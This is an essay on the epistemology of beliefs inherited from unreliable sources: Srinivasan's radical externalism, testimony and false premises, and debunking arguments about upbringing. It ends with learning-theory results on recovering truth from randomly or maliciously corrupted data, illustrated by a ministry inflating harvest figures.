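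Most internalists would have to call this belief justified, because Radha reasons well from everything available to her. Srinivasan thinks it surely isn't. A patriarchal illusion has shaped what other people tell Radha, her feelings of shame and even her attempts at reflection, so none of these gives her reliable access to the truth about her situation. She can't be blamed for that, but Srinivasan insists that being blameless is different from being justified.

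Srinivasan's Racist Dinner Table is a contrasting case. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a friend from university. The friend's father is generous and polite, yet she comes away convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She can't point to anything he did. In fact he is racist, and Nour has unconsciously picked up subtle cues that she reliably detects. Srinivasan judges that Nour's belief is justified and that Nour knows it, although she has no idea how she knows.

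Srinivasan matches these people with stock examples that philosophers have used to support internalism. Radha resembles the demon's victim or a brain in a vat, because all three reason faultlessly under a systematic illusion. Nour resembles Norman, a character Laurence BonJour invented in 1980. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence of his power. He finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. Most people call Norman's belief unjustified and the brain's belief justified. Srinivasan argues that anyone who gives those verdicts but the opposite ones about Nour and Radha has to explain the difference.

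Her own explanation is that Nour and Radha live under "bad ideology", meaning widespread false beliefs that help sustain a system of oppression, which sustains them in turn. She thinks that in such cases we care less about whether a person has been conscientious than about how the system has affected her access to the truth. She grants that this explanation is psychological and doesn't prove externalism.

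An internalist might suspect that the verdicts just reflect left-wing sympathies. Srinivasan answers with the case of Thomas, who grew up in a community where everyone approves of abortion. She asks us to suppose that abortion really is wrong and that Thomas senses this despite what everyone tells him. Although she thinks abortion is permissible, she judges that Thomas would be justified. His case is a good check on her verdict about Nour, but it helps less with Radha, because Thomas sees through what he was taught and Radha doesn't. Srinivasan also imagines a woman who wrongly believes, after careful thought and on the word of her friends and family, that she deserves the last slice of cake. Srinivasan suspects that internalists will be more willing to call this belief justified, which suggests that what a belief is about can sway our verdicts.

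Srinivasan's own theory also applies well beyond ideology. In a note, she accepts a form of externalism on which only true beliefs can be justified. If so, the villager's belief about the harvest and Johnny's belief about girls are unjustified, as is every other false belief, however carefully formed. Bad ideology would then explain why people find Srinivasan's verdict on Radha appealing, but Radha's belief would be unjustified simply because it is false.

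### Does being told something count as evidence?

Schwarz, in *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, shares Srinivasan's intuitions about the cases but denies that the pairs match. The brain in a vat seems to see hands, and how things look is evidence of how they are. Radha has only heard people defend a view. Schwarz rejects any general principle that hearing people defend a view is evidence for it, so he can deny that Radha's evidence supports her belief and remain an internalist. He finds Norman's belief suspicious because everyone has ample evidence that people don't learn a president's whereabouts by clairvoyance, whereas there is nothing strange about picking up on a dinner host's manner.

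His answer on Radha conflicts with Begby's claim that testimony can be strong evidence. Applied widely, it would also call into question the many beliefs that people base on reports. A narrower version is more plausible. The ministry was in a position to weigh the grain, so its report would normally be good evidence of how much there was. It's much less clear that Radha's elders were in a position to find out what wives deserve.

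Johnson King (2020), in *Radical Internalism*, shares Srinivasan's politics but thinks internalism suits them better. She describes Alice, a white woman who senses that Liam, a Black colleague, treats her dismissively because she is a woman. When she confronts him, he replies that people constantly misread Black men as aggressive, and reminds her of several occasions when he was especially gracious. Alice brushes this aside because she is sure that things are as they seem to her. Johnson King thinks Alice's belief is poorly justified, even if she is a reliable detector of sexism and Liam is wrong. If that is right, reliable sensitivity isn't enough for justification, and a Nour who has no inkling that she can detect racism and simply believes whatever pops into her head is poorly justified too. A more realistic Nour would have some idea, from long experience, that she is good at noticing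 racism, and an internalist can call her justified.

For Johnson King, people earn justification by looking for gaps in their evidence, asking how their own position in society might distort it, and listening to those who may see better. Justification comes in degrees, and nobody is ever fully justified. If Radha has repeatedly questioned her belief and returned to it each time, she is therefore "fairly well-justified". Johnson King argues that this verdict gives Radha credit for thinking without endorsing patriarchy, whereas the externalist verdict treats her as a helpless dupe. Johnson King admits that her view has an uncomfortable consequence, which is that Radha is less justified if oppression has so damaged her confidence that she never examines the matter.

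This account distinguishes two villagers whom Srinivasan's theory would treat alike. One accepts the bulletin's figure without checking it. The other compares it with the freight and mill records, which officials have altered to match. The second villager is better justified and will also be more confident in the same false figure.

### Excused or justified?

Externalists can say, as Srinivasan does, that Radha and the villager are excused for their beliefs but not justified in holding them. Similarly, a driver who runs over a dog while backing out carefully is excused, but she wasn't justified in killing it. Timothy Williamson says the same about the demon's victim. He supports this with an example, which Srinivasan discusses, of a perfectly consistent Nazi who has a strong intuition that he ought to kill certain people. If the Nazi's belief is justified, Williamson asks, why isn't he justified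 in acting on it? Paul Boghossian replies that internalists designed their notion of justification to be compatible with massive falsehood, and that a justified belief doesn't automatically imply anything about what the Nazi has reason to do.

Other philosophers think the appeal to excuses evades the problem. Boult's *Epistemic normativity and the justification-excuse distinction* (2017) takes up Mikkel Gerken's charge that the appeal is ad hoc. *On justifications and excuses* (2017) criticizes it at length as an answer to the demon problem. Jessica Brown objects that Williamson's account of excuses would excuse some people who believe recklessly. Littlejohn's *A justification for excuses* replies to her criticisms of the view that a belief is justified only if it amounts to knowledge.

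A simpler difficulty is that excuses apply to too many beliefs. Pettigrew (2021), in *Radical epistemology, structural explanations, and epistemic weaponry*, points out that if somebody secretly implants a belief in my brain, I have an excuse for holding it but no justification. The same is true if I make a small slip in a hurried calculation. Suppose one villager reads the bulletin correctly and another, who is exhausted, misreads 150 as 510. Both have an excuse, but "excused" doesn't capture the fact that only the first has responded correctly to his evidence. Externalists can also call the first villager something like "reasonable", but then they have conceded most of what Cohen wanted.

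Pettigrew recommends recognising two concepts of justification, so that both sides can keep using the word. He compares "justified" with "probable". If you know that a coin is biased but not which way, you should be equally confident of heads and tails, even though the coin tends to land on one more often. The two outcomes are equally probable in one sense but not in another, and philosophers responded to that ambiguity by recognising two concepts of probability.

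Both the internalist and the externalist concepts of justification are useful. Suppose Jeremy pours a guest what he has every reason to think is gin, but someone has swapped the bottle for one of paint stripper. To decide whether Jeremy is to blame, we ask whether he was justified in the internalist sense. We need the externalist sense for Littlejohn's example, in which Harry aims a gun at a man he takes for Bobby, who is out to harm him. A bystander who stops Harry from shooting wrongs Harry if the man is Bobby, but not if he is Bobby's harmless twin, however reasonable Harry's mistake.

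Pettigrew also shows why the internalist concept is useful to anyone trying to protect people from deception. Suppose a DNA test wrongly matches 1% of innocent people, and the police arrest the first person who matches in a town of 100,000 with one murderer. About 1,000 innocent townspeople would also match, so the chance that this suspect is guilty is roughly one in a thousand. An unscrupulous prosecutor who mentions only the 1% can expect the jury to put the chance of guilt at 99%. This trick depends on bad reasoning, so a lesson in statistics would defeat it. Gaslighting, which means persuading someone to distrust her own sound judgement, usually works on people who respond sensibly to what they are told, and so does the ministry's deception. The villager needs better evidence, because teaching him to reason better would not help.

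Pluralism seems the right conclusion about inherited error, because the two assessments measure different things and the villager passes only one. He has handled his evidence well, but that evidence does not reflect the actual harvest.

### True words from speakers who don't know

Bad sources can also produce true beliefs, and some of these may be knowledge. The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey devised two well-known counterexamples to the common view that speakers can't pass on knowledge they don't have. She discusses both in *Learning from Words* (2008).

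In the first, a creationist schoolteacher considers it her duty to teach the curriculum, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, so she doesn't know it. Her pupils believe her and seem to come to know it. A defender of the bucket picture can answer that the biologists behind her textbook knew it, and that their knowledge reached the pupils through her.

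Lackey's consistent liar case involves no such expert. Brain damage has left a woman who consistently mistakes deer for horses and also consistently lies about the animals she sees. Whenever she has seen a deer and believes it was a horse, she says it was a deer. Her reports are almost always true, and her neighbours rely on them. If they learn from her that there is a deer nearby, they know something that she disbelieves and that nobody told her. They don't have to decode her lies, because the two faults cancel out before she speaks. Lackey concludes that learning from a speaker depends on the reliability of the speaker's statements, whatever the speaker believes.

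The creationist teacher is the more persuasive example, because teachers like her exist and a curriculum clearly links her words to the facts. The liar example is so contrived that some people may refuse to call the neighbours' belief knowledge. But it is hard to say what the neighbours lack that they would have if the liar saw and spoke normally.

### Knowledge from a false premise

In 2005, Ted Warfield started the recent debate about whether people can know something they inferred from a falsehood. In his example, someone miscounts the 52 people in a room as 53 and infers that there are fewer than 100. Most people would say that she knows this. In Peter Klein's example (2008), the falsehood is deliberate. Virginia's parents tell her that Santa will put presents under the tree on Christmas Eve. She infers that there will be presents there on Christmas morning, and Klein says that she knows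 it.

Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, deny that a false premise ever does this work. In their view, the woman who counts the room relies on two truths about her own method:

1. Her count came to 53.
2. In a room like this, her counts are accurate to within about five either way.

From these it follows that there are at most about 58 people, well under 100. If she also believes that there are exactly 53, her conclusion does not depend on that belief, so she has knowledge despite a falsehood rather than from one. Earlier critics had said that she relies on a vaguer belief, that there are approximately 53 people, but Hofmann and Kohl doubt that people always have such beliefs or rely on them. They treat Virginia a little differently. She knows that there were presents under the tree in previous years, which is a good reason to expect them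 again without relying on her belief in Santa.

They have a good reason for not wanting knowledge to depend on a falsehood. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who have justified true beliefs but lack knowledge because they are right by luck. In many such examples, the person reasons from a false premise. Anyone who thinks the woman knows there are fewer than 100 people has to explain why her false premise doesn't prevent knowledge when the false premises in those examples do.

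But Hofmann and Kohl say that she doesn't know there are fewer than 100 people unless she knows how accurate her counting is. This seems too demanding, because children count the people in a room without ever having thought about margins of error. Hofmann and Kohl can reply that everyone learns from ordinary experience that counts are imprecise, though this is less convincing the younger the child is.

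### What the hearer has to grasp

The harvest figures can also lead to a true conclusion. The villager reads that the first harvest was 150 tonnes and the second 120, and infers that the second year was worse. Both premises are false, but the conclusion is true, and because the ministry's multiplier never changes, he would have been right about the order whatever the size of the harvests. Suppose instead that officials had made up the figures without looking in the barn, and happened to write 150 and 120. He would have reached the same true conclusion by the same reasoning, but he would have been right by luck.

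Lackey's speakers have the same sort of stability. The curriculum makes the teacher's words match the biology, and the liar's two faults make her words match the animals. The person counting in Warfield's example could have miscounted by several people in either direction and still reached a true conclusion. Virginia's parents will put out the presents whether or not Santa exists. In each case, the arrangement that includes the falsehood would have led to a true belief in other circumstances too.

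Philosophers who think that such a connection is enough will say that the villager knows the second year was worse. Anyone who thinks Nour knows, though she has no idea what makes her right, can be expected to agree. By Hofmann and Kohl's standard, the villager would also need to know that the ministry's figures put the years in the right order. He believes this, but only because he thinks the figures are accurate. The liar's neighbours are in a better position, because if they have ever gone to look for a deer she reported, they have found one. They are mistaken about how her reports come to be true, but they have evidence that the reports are true.

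The villager's ranking of the years is therefore fragile in a way that theirs isn't. If he learns that the ministry inflates its harvest figures, but not that it uses the same multiplier every year, he will no longer have a good reason to think that the second year was worse, although it was.

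## Does finding out that a belief was inherited give a reason to doubt it?

If the villager learns that the ministry inflates its figures, he has an obvious reason to stop believing them. People more often discover something vaguer, that they hold a belief because of where they grew up. The Persian theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, recalls in his autobiography, *Deliverance from Error*, that when he was young he noticed that Christian children always grew up Christian, Jewish children Jewish and Muslim children Muslim. He also knew a saying of the Prophet that every child is born with a sound natural disposition, and that its parents then make it a Jew, a Christian or a Zoroastrian. He soon lost confidence in inherited beliefs.

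The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the Stewart Cohen of the demon argument) had a similar experience with a belief he had reached by argument. Vavova (2016) recounts in *Irrelevant Influences* that Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. He came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is ("some bachelors are rich"). He later realised that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept this distinction, while those from Harvard, where Willard Quine had attacked it, tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

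Every belief owes something to accidents of upbringing and teaching. If these accidents always made a belief irrational, hardly any belief would be rational. But if they never mattered, someone who discovered that he had been brainwashed could rationally carry on believing as before.

### The debunking argument

Philosophers call an argument that discredits a belief by explaining where it came from a debunking argument. Applied to upbringing, it runs as follows:

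1. I believe p because of my upbringing.
2. My upbringing would have led me to believe p whether or not p was true.
3. So I should lower my confidence in p.

The word "because" in the opening premise can introduce a reason as well as a cause. White's (2010) example in *You just believe that because* is his belief that Tom's baby is a boy, which rests on a memory. The memory helps explain why he has the belief, and it is also his grounds for it. An upbringing can supply grounds too, as when a teacher takes a class through a proof. Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, therefore counts a factor as irrelevant only if it has no bearing on the truth of the belief or on whether the person has evidence for it. Cohen can't defend his belief by saying that his education gave him evidence for it, since the Harvard students had the same evidence.

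Cohen's discovery does not establish the second premise either. He learned that he would have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard, but that doesn't mean Oxford would have taught it to him even if it were false. Similarly, a child who grows up among people who think the Earth is flat will probably agree with them, but this doesn't show that ordinary schools would teach that the Earth is round even if it were flat.

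The premise also picks out the wrong beliefs. If the first harvest had been 150 tonnes, as the villager believes, the ministry would have published 225, and he would have believed that instead. So it is not true that he would have believed in a harvest of 150 tonnes whether or not there was one, yet his belief is false. The premise is hard to apply to arithmetic for a different reason: seven and five could not have made anything but 12, so it makes little sense to ask what schools would have taught if they had.

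A better question is whether the upbringing is a reliable guide to the subject, which is how Vavova understands the worry. Al-Ghazali's observation is relevant because the three religions contradict one another, so at most one can be entirely true. If each had the same number of children, at least two-thirds of them would be learning a religion that is false in some respect. This argument does not apply to arithmetic, because the children of all three communities learn the same sums.

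The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have denied that people should become less confident in a belief because the upbringing that gave it to them was unreliable. If Cohen's arguments for the distinction are good, they are still good after Cohen finds out why he accepts them, and he was lucky to have gone to Oxford. Vavova replies that this would let people ignore evidence that plainly matters. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made him believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, although the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

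### Is the real problem disagreement?

White thinks that discovering a belief's origin does not by itself give a reason to doubt it. In Vavova's account of his argument, the discovery troubles us only because of something else, such as disagreement. Cohen, for example, learns that able graduate students at Harvard, with the same evidence, reject the analytic/synthetic distinction, which he accepts. White also considers a case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would reject the distinction. White accepts that Cohen should still worry, but argues that the plausible explanations of why he should again involve disagreement.

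Vavova answers that people can have reason to doubt an inherited belief even if nobody disputes it. If a dictator has brainwashed the whole population, a citizen who finds out should not be reassured by everyone's agreement. The objection matters for coherent falsehoods because a ministry that controls every schoolbook can remove dissent along with the truth. A defender of White could say that news of brainwashing is a separate source of doubt and that the belief's origin adds nothing to it. But that defender would then be accepting that facts about origins matter when they are evidence of error, and would disagree with Vavova only about how to classify them.

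### Elga on pilots and coin tosses

In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) argues that the discovery should reduce someone's confidence only if it suggests that she has broken her own standards of reasoning. He compares Cohen with a pilot who has calculated that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair her judgement without making her feel ill. She should become much less confident in her calculation, even if she did it perfectly. Cohen is in the same position if Harvard and Oxford teach the same standards but students at both are too easily impressed by the local experts.

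This may be common outside philosophy. McKenna's *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief* discusses psychological research suggesting that people assess evidence on politically charged scientific questions, such as global warming, to fit their existing political beliefs. Few people would defend assessing evidence this way. By Elga's test, anyone with reason to think she does this should be less confident in the conclusions she reaches.

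Elga reaches the opposite verdict if the two universities instil different standards and their students apply them perfectly. Cohen might still reason that somebody's standards must be wrong, that he had at least a 50% chance of ending up with an unjustified view, and that he has no independent reason to think he was lucky. Elga replies that this is no more troubling than the general sceptical point that a perfectly coherent set of beliefs can be unjustified. Both arguments infer "I can't reasonably be confident that I avoided error" from "I have no independent reason to think I avoided it". Whatever is wrong with this inference in the sceptic's argument is also wrong with it in Cohen's.

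But Elga's comparison leaves out the 50%. Cohen has learned something about how likely people in his position are to be wrong, while a sceptic points out only that they could be.

Elga also argues that it must sometimes be reasonable to say "I got lucky". In his example, Jill's parents confess that they tossed a coin when she and her twin brother Jack were babies. As a result, Jill got a treatment that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive, and Jack got one with the opposite effect. If no reasonable person could stand by a judgement while believing that a coin toss had determined it, then no reasonable person could ever learn that a toss had determined her judgements. Elga finds this absurd, since Jill's parents could show her a video of the toss.

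But he has to assume that the treatment also affects how Jill responds to learning about it, so that her eventual view about God is partly due to the coin. Most upbringings leave more freedom than this. Someone who realises that she got her religion from her parents can suspend judgement, which makes it harder for her to defend keeping her old confidence and calling herself lucky.

### Vavova's principle

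Vavova bases her own account on the difference between possible and probable error. In her main example, you take part in an experiment in which you watch a short video and then read data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that primed them to interpret the data in a particular way, and that all of these participants did. The experimenters can't tell you which video you saw.

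You can't defend your belief by replying that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you must therefore have been lucky enough to see the harmless video. The experimenter has less reason to doubt her own belief, because she knows that hidden cues might have influenced her too but has no evidence that they probably did.

Vavova puts your chance of having seen the cues at 50%. If the cues favoured pet therapy and the harmless video left some people unconvinced, the chance is higher for anyone who was convinced. For example, if everyone who saw the cues was convinced but only half of those who saw the harmless video were, two out of every three convinced participants had seen the cues.

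Her Good Independent Reason Principle requires people to revise their confidence in a claim, as far as they can, to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. To judge this independently, they must set aside the claim and their arguments and evidence for it. Being "mistaken" includes being biased, irrational or unreliable, as well as having a false belief. Confidence may need to go up or down, depending on how the influence affected the belief. Someone who finds that her schooling made her underrate a theory should become more confident in it.

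On this principle, Cohen should worry, provided that there is a fact of the matter about the distinction. At least one of the two universities must be misleading its students, and it might be Oxford, since he considered them equally good when he set aside his own view of the distinction. He could worry less if he had reason to think that Quine was extremely charismatic and A. J. Ayer, at Oxford, was boring, because Harvard students would then be more likely to be swayed by their teacher's charisma.

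Vavova rejects the stricter principle that people should lose confidence whenever they lack independent reason to think they are not mistaken. Nobody could meet this standard, because nobody has independent reason to think they aren't a brain in a vat.

### Two pupils

Anna learned at school that seven eights are 56. Bruno, in the same classroom, learned that his country has never started a war, although it invaded its neighbour a century ago. Each heard it from a confident teacher, read it in a textbook, and has never met anyone who denies it. If someone tells them they believe these things only because of their schooling, both can answer that their teachers seemed to know the subject and that they have no reason to think the school misled them.

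Vavova's principle allows both Anna and Bruno to stay confident. When Anna sets aside her multiplication tables, nothing else she knows suggests that schools get them wrong, and when Bruno sets aside what he learned about his country's wars, he has no evidence against the school. Their own accounts of their upbringing don't show which of them is wrong.

Suppose they now see the schoolbooks from across the border. Anna finds the same tables. Bruno finds a date for the invasion and a list of towns that his country's army burned. He can't dismiss this by saying that his country has never started a war, because that is the claim in question. Without relying on that claim, he still knows that the two school systems contradict each other and that governments like to flatter their own nations, which is good reason to be less confident. He doesn't have to accept the neighbour's version, since the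 neighbour's government has a similar motive.

Under Vavova's principle, Bruno may be as confident as Anna until he sees the foreign books, so a government can keep him from having a reason to doubt by banning them. This is uncomfortable, but the principle concerns how to respond to evidence of error, and Bruno has none. Johnson King would expect him to have looked for gaps in his evidence. The stricter principle that Vavova rejects would require Bruno to doubt at once, but it would also require Anna to doubt her arithmetic unless she could show, without using arithmetic, that it was reliable.

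### Judging an inheritance by inherited standards

Bruno might go to the archives to find out which textbook is right. He trusts dated documents more than patriotic songs because his teachers taught him to. To check whether they were right, he needs another standard, such as how well documents have settled past disputes, and he learned to respect that from somebody too. He can go on like this forever, argue in a circle, or stop at a standard he has not examined.

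Going back over the arguments for a belief will not help someone who suspects that her upbringing is why she finds them more convincing than their rivals, as an essay on Big Think explains.

Al-Ghazali took such doubts much further than most people do. After losing his inherited beliefs, he doubted his senses, because a star looks as small as a coin. He then doubted reason, because something might exist that would correct it as reason corrects the senses. He could not argue his way out, since any proof would have needed premises he no longer accepted. He recovered after about two months and attributed this to a light that God had cast into his heart.

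Vavova's principle doesn't apply to doubts this general. She imagines that everything Cohen believes rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have no way to judge whether he was likely to be wrong, so he could not have an independent reason to revise. This limits what we can expect him to do, but it doesn't assure him that he is right.

Srinivasan uses "genealogical anxiety" to mean the worry that exposing the accidental origins of our beliefs will undermine them. In *Genealogical Anxiety*, an interview in The ORB, she argues that debunking arguments tend to defeat themselves. For example, someone might argue that belief in God is unjustified because believers could easily have lacked it. This assumes that any belief people could easily have lacked is unjustified. But a philosopher who accepts that premise could easily have lacked it too, if she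 had studied elsewhere, so if the argument is sound, she has no good reason to accept its premise. Srinivasan points out that this may not be reassuring, because if we find such premises convincing, the conflict is within our own thinking.

Self-defeat is a serious problem for anyone who argues that all accidental beliefs are suspect. Bruno avoids it because he has specific reasons to doubt his history textbook. Another country's book contradicts it, and his government had a motive to mislead him. The same government probably taught him to read and count, but he has no comparable reason to distrust those lessons.

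Srinivasan thinks that studying the origins of beliefs is useful even if it doesn't show them to be unjustified, because it can show that people were wrong to think a social arrangement was necessary. Suppose Bruno's textbook also teaches that his people have always lived under kings, and he discovers that a court historian invented the early ones. He may realise that his people could live without a king, which would leave the monarchy without a defence if its only defence was that nothing else was possible.

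### Rebuilding the ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others to do it. On this view, Bruno does not need to justify all his standards before he uses any of them. He can rely on his arithmetic, his reading and the postmarks on soldiers' letters to work out when the army crossed the border. If he later has reason to suspect the postmarks, he can check them against other evidence.

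This is a reasonable answer to the regress for someone whose beliefs are mostly sound, but it doesn't help if all the beliefs share the same fault. The villager who checked the bulletins against the altered freight and mill records was doing what Neurath recommends, and it only made him surer of the wrong figure.

People who start with different beliefs may also end up with different sets of beliefs, each of them consistent. Elga imagines Harvard and Oxford students who have each brought their judgements and standards into complete harmony and who still disagree. Further adjustment of the same kind would not resolve their disagreement. The order in which someone revises their beliefs can matter too. If Bruno begins by trusting his government, he may conclude that the soldiers' letters are forgeries, and if he begins by trusting the letters, he will conclude that the textbook is false. He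 could make the rest of his beliefs consistent with either conclusion.

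## When can the truth be recovered from false data?

The harvest bulletins, like Bruno's evidence about the war, fit more than one consistent account, and here we can show exactly why reading more of them won't help determine which account is true.

Two complete accounts of the district fit the published figures exactly. In one, the ministry was honest and the harvests were 150, 120 and 180 tonnes. In the other, the harvests were 100, 80 and 120 tonnes, and the ministry multiplied each by 1.5.

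Bayes' rule gives the effect that evidence should have on someone's confidence in two rival hypotheses:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence under one hypothesis ÷ its probability under the other)

Suppose a villager starts out thinking the honest account is nine times as likely as the dishonest one. The bulletins have a probability of 1 under both accounts, so reading them multiplies his odds by 1 and leaves them at 9 to 1, even if the ministry goes on publishing in the same way for three hundred years. A neighbour who starts out thinking the dishonest account is four times as likely will not move either. Both can reason faultlessly from every bulletin without coming any closer to agreement.

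The accurate tables of rainfall and sown area can't settle which account is true, because they also fit the honest account, in which each hectare yields 50% more in the same weather. They would help someone who already knew how much a hectare of such land can yield, since 150 tonnes might be more than the fields could produce. Such knowledge is an outside check, meaning evidence about the world that did not pass through the suspect sources.

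Two hypotheses are identifiable from a given kind of data if a learner could distinguish them with enough of that data. The two accounts of the district are not identifiable from the bulletins, because both assign the same probability to any set of bulletins the ministry might publish.

A learner may be able to answer one question from a corpus but not another. Both accounts put the years in the same order, so a learner that considers only these two accounts can be sure of the order but not the tonnage. If officials might also have invented the figures, the rainfall tables do help, because invented figures are unlikely to rise and fall with the rain.

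### Falsehoods that destroy no information

Multiplying a harvest figure by 1.5 makes it false but loses no information, because anyone who knows the multiplier can divide by it to recover the true figure. Information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives a general way to measure how much information about the truth remains in false data.

Suppose a witness answers yes/no questions, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. Each of her answers is false with probability p, independently of the others. On average, an answer then provides

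1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A completely reliable answer provides one bit. Engineers call 1 − H(p) the capacity of the channel. It is 0.53 bits if one answer in ten is false, and zero if half are false, because the answers are then no better than coin tosses. It rises back to 0.53 bits if nine in ten are false, and to one bit if all are. Someone who knows that a witness always lies can learn as much from her as from an honest witness, by reversing whatever she says. The neighbours of Lackey's consistent liar never had to do this.

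A listener who doesn't know which kind of witness he has is worse off. Angluin and Laird point out in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988) that when the error rate p is above one half, the reports are equally good evidence that the opposite is true and the error rate is 1 − p. If the listener thinks the witness is equally likely to always lie or always tell the truth, he learns nothing from a single yes-or-no answer. After a thousand answers, he has two possibilities left: her list of answers, or the same list with every answer flipped. If he then finds out the truth about one of the questions for himself, he can work out the other 999.

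### Random mistakes

Angluin and Laird mainly studied a learner whose teacher makes independent random mistakes. Their example is a new customs official learning to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, inspectors search every traveller and record whether he was smuggling, but each record is wrong with probability p. The official has a fixed set of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest records.

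Take a rule that is wrong about a fraction d of travellers. It disagrees with a record in two situations: the rule is wrong and the record is right, which has probability d(1 − p), or the rule is right and the record is wrong, which has probability (1 − d)p. Adding these gives the rate of disagreement:

p + d(1 − 2p)

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction p of the records. As long as p is below one half, every worse rule disagrees with more. If 40% of the records are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of them and a rule that is wrong about a fifth of travellers disagrees with 44%. Without recording errors, the gap between these rules would be 20 percentage points instead of four. The official therefore needs more records to identify the correct rule.

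How many more depends on the factor 1 − 2p. In a recent version of the theorem, Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, shows that it is enough to have

2 ln(2N/δ) ÷ [e²(1 − 2p)²]

records, where N is the number of candidate rules, e is the error the official will tolerate and δ is the chance of failure he will accept. Angluin and Laird's official wants to be 98% sure of getting a rule that is right about 80% of travellers. If he has 1,000 candidate rules, about 900 records are enough when 10% of them are wrong. He needs about 14,400 by this formula when 40% are wrong, and about 1.4 million when 49% are. A cleverer method could not avoid this growth. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that for sufficiently rich sets of rules the factor 1/(1 − 2p)² applies even to a learner with a quantum computer that receives its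 examples as quantum states.

The official doesn't need to know p in advance and only has to assume that it is below one half. The correct rule disagrees with a fraction p of the records, and no rule is expected to disagree with fewer, so the lowest rate of disagreement he finds is an estimate of p.

He also has to assume that the inspectors are equally fallible about everyone, which is much less likely. An example adapted from Angluin and Laird shows what can go wrong if they aren't. Suppose 10% of travellers are merchants, 90% are sailors, and all are smuggling. The inspectors miss the contraband of 60% of the merchants and 48% of the sailors, so 49.2% of the records are wrong, which is less than half. The correct rule, "everyone smuggles", disagrees with those 49.2%. The false rule, "only sailors smuggle", disagrees with 47.2%, because it matches the inspectors' usual mistake about merchants,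 so more records will make the official surer of the false rule.

If the inspectors were right more often than not about each kind of traveller, the correct rule would still have the lowest expected disagreement, even if they made more errors about some kinds than others. Theorists call such errors Massart noise, and Diochnos suggests that it is more realistic because people find some cases harder to label than others. The learner is misled when most of the records on a subject are wrong, as with the placeholder pages in the tobacco archive, even if the records on other subjects are accurate.

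### Deliberate mistakes

A learner can tolerate much less error if someone chooses where the errors go. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* studies a worst case that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. With probability p, an adversary supplies the example the learner receives; otherwise the example is genuine and correctly labelled. The adversary knows the correct rule, can follow the learner's calculations, and can invent both the example and its label.

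Kearns and Li proved that, however much data and computing power a learner has, it can't be sure of getting its error below e unless p is less than e/(1 + e). For an error of 10%, the limit on p is one example in eleven, or about 9.1%.

Diochnos gives a simple proof, a smaller version of the argument about the two accounts of the district. Suppose 90% of travellers are farmers and 10% are sailors. The official knows that farmers don't smuggle and must find out whether sailors do. If he gets this wrong, he misjudges 10% of travellers, which is just too many. The adversary controls one record in eleven and always uses it to enter a sailor with the wrong label.

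1. Ten records in eleven are genuine, and a tenth of these concern sailors. So one record in eleven describes a sailor correctly.
2. The adversary's records make up another one in eleven, and each describes a sailor incorrectly.
3. The official therefore sees equal numbers of sailors with each label, and he would see exactly the same if the truth about sailors were the opposite.

He can only guess. Random errors at the same rate would have done him little harm, because most would have fallen on farmers, leaving about ten in eleven of the sailors' records correct. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes this as the general pattern. Many learning methods can reach any accuracy when errors are random and their rate is below one half. In several models where an adversary chooses the errors, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is roughly the error rate of the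 data. Even below Kearns and Li's limit, a learner needs more examples as the error rate approaches the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number needed includes a term that quadruples each time the gap between the error rate and the limit halves.

The official can reduce his expected error by tossing a coin for each sailor. He will then be wrong about half of the sailors, or 5% of all travellers, whichever answer is correct. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that this works in general. With malicious errors at rate p, the best error a learner can guarantee is about p/(1 − p) if it must always give the same answer to the same case, and half that if it may randomise. Researchers had known since 1999 that no learner could beat the lower figure, but not whether one could reach it with a reasonable number of examples.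 The official still learns nothing about sailors by tossing a coin, and only avoids the risk of being wrong about all of them.

These guarantees hold against the worst possible adversary, but an actual ministry won't know how its readers reason. Blanc also points out that the standard proof of this kind depends on a single case that keeps coming up, as the sailors do here. But a falsifier with one subject to protect can easily create a similar case. If three in every hundred printed statements are false, as in the villager's reading, Blanc's formula gives an overall error of only about 3%, but the learner may still be wrong about every harvest.

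### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A learner can also fail because it never considered the true explanation of its data. Suppose inspectors visit the district's barns and report whether each is full. Only 20% of the barns are full, but the inspectors take bribes and report half of the others as full too, so they report 60% of the barns as full. The villager trusts the inspectors and thinks that either 20% or 50% of the barns are full, with equal probability.

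The inspectors report six of the first ten barns as full. If the inspectors were honest, this sequence of reports would have a probability of 0.5¹⁰ if half of the barns were full, and 0.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, about 37 times smaller, if 20% were full. The villager now favours 50% over 20% by 37 to 1. After a hundred reports in the same proportions, the odds are more than a million billion to one. He has rejected the correct share, 20%, with near certainty because he considered it only in combination with honest inspectors.

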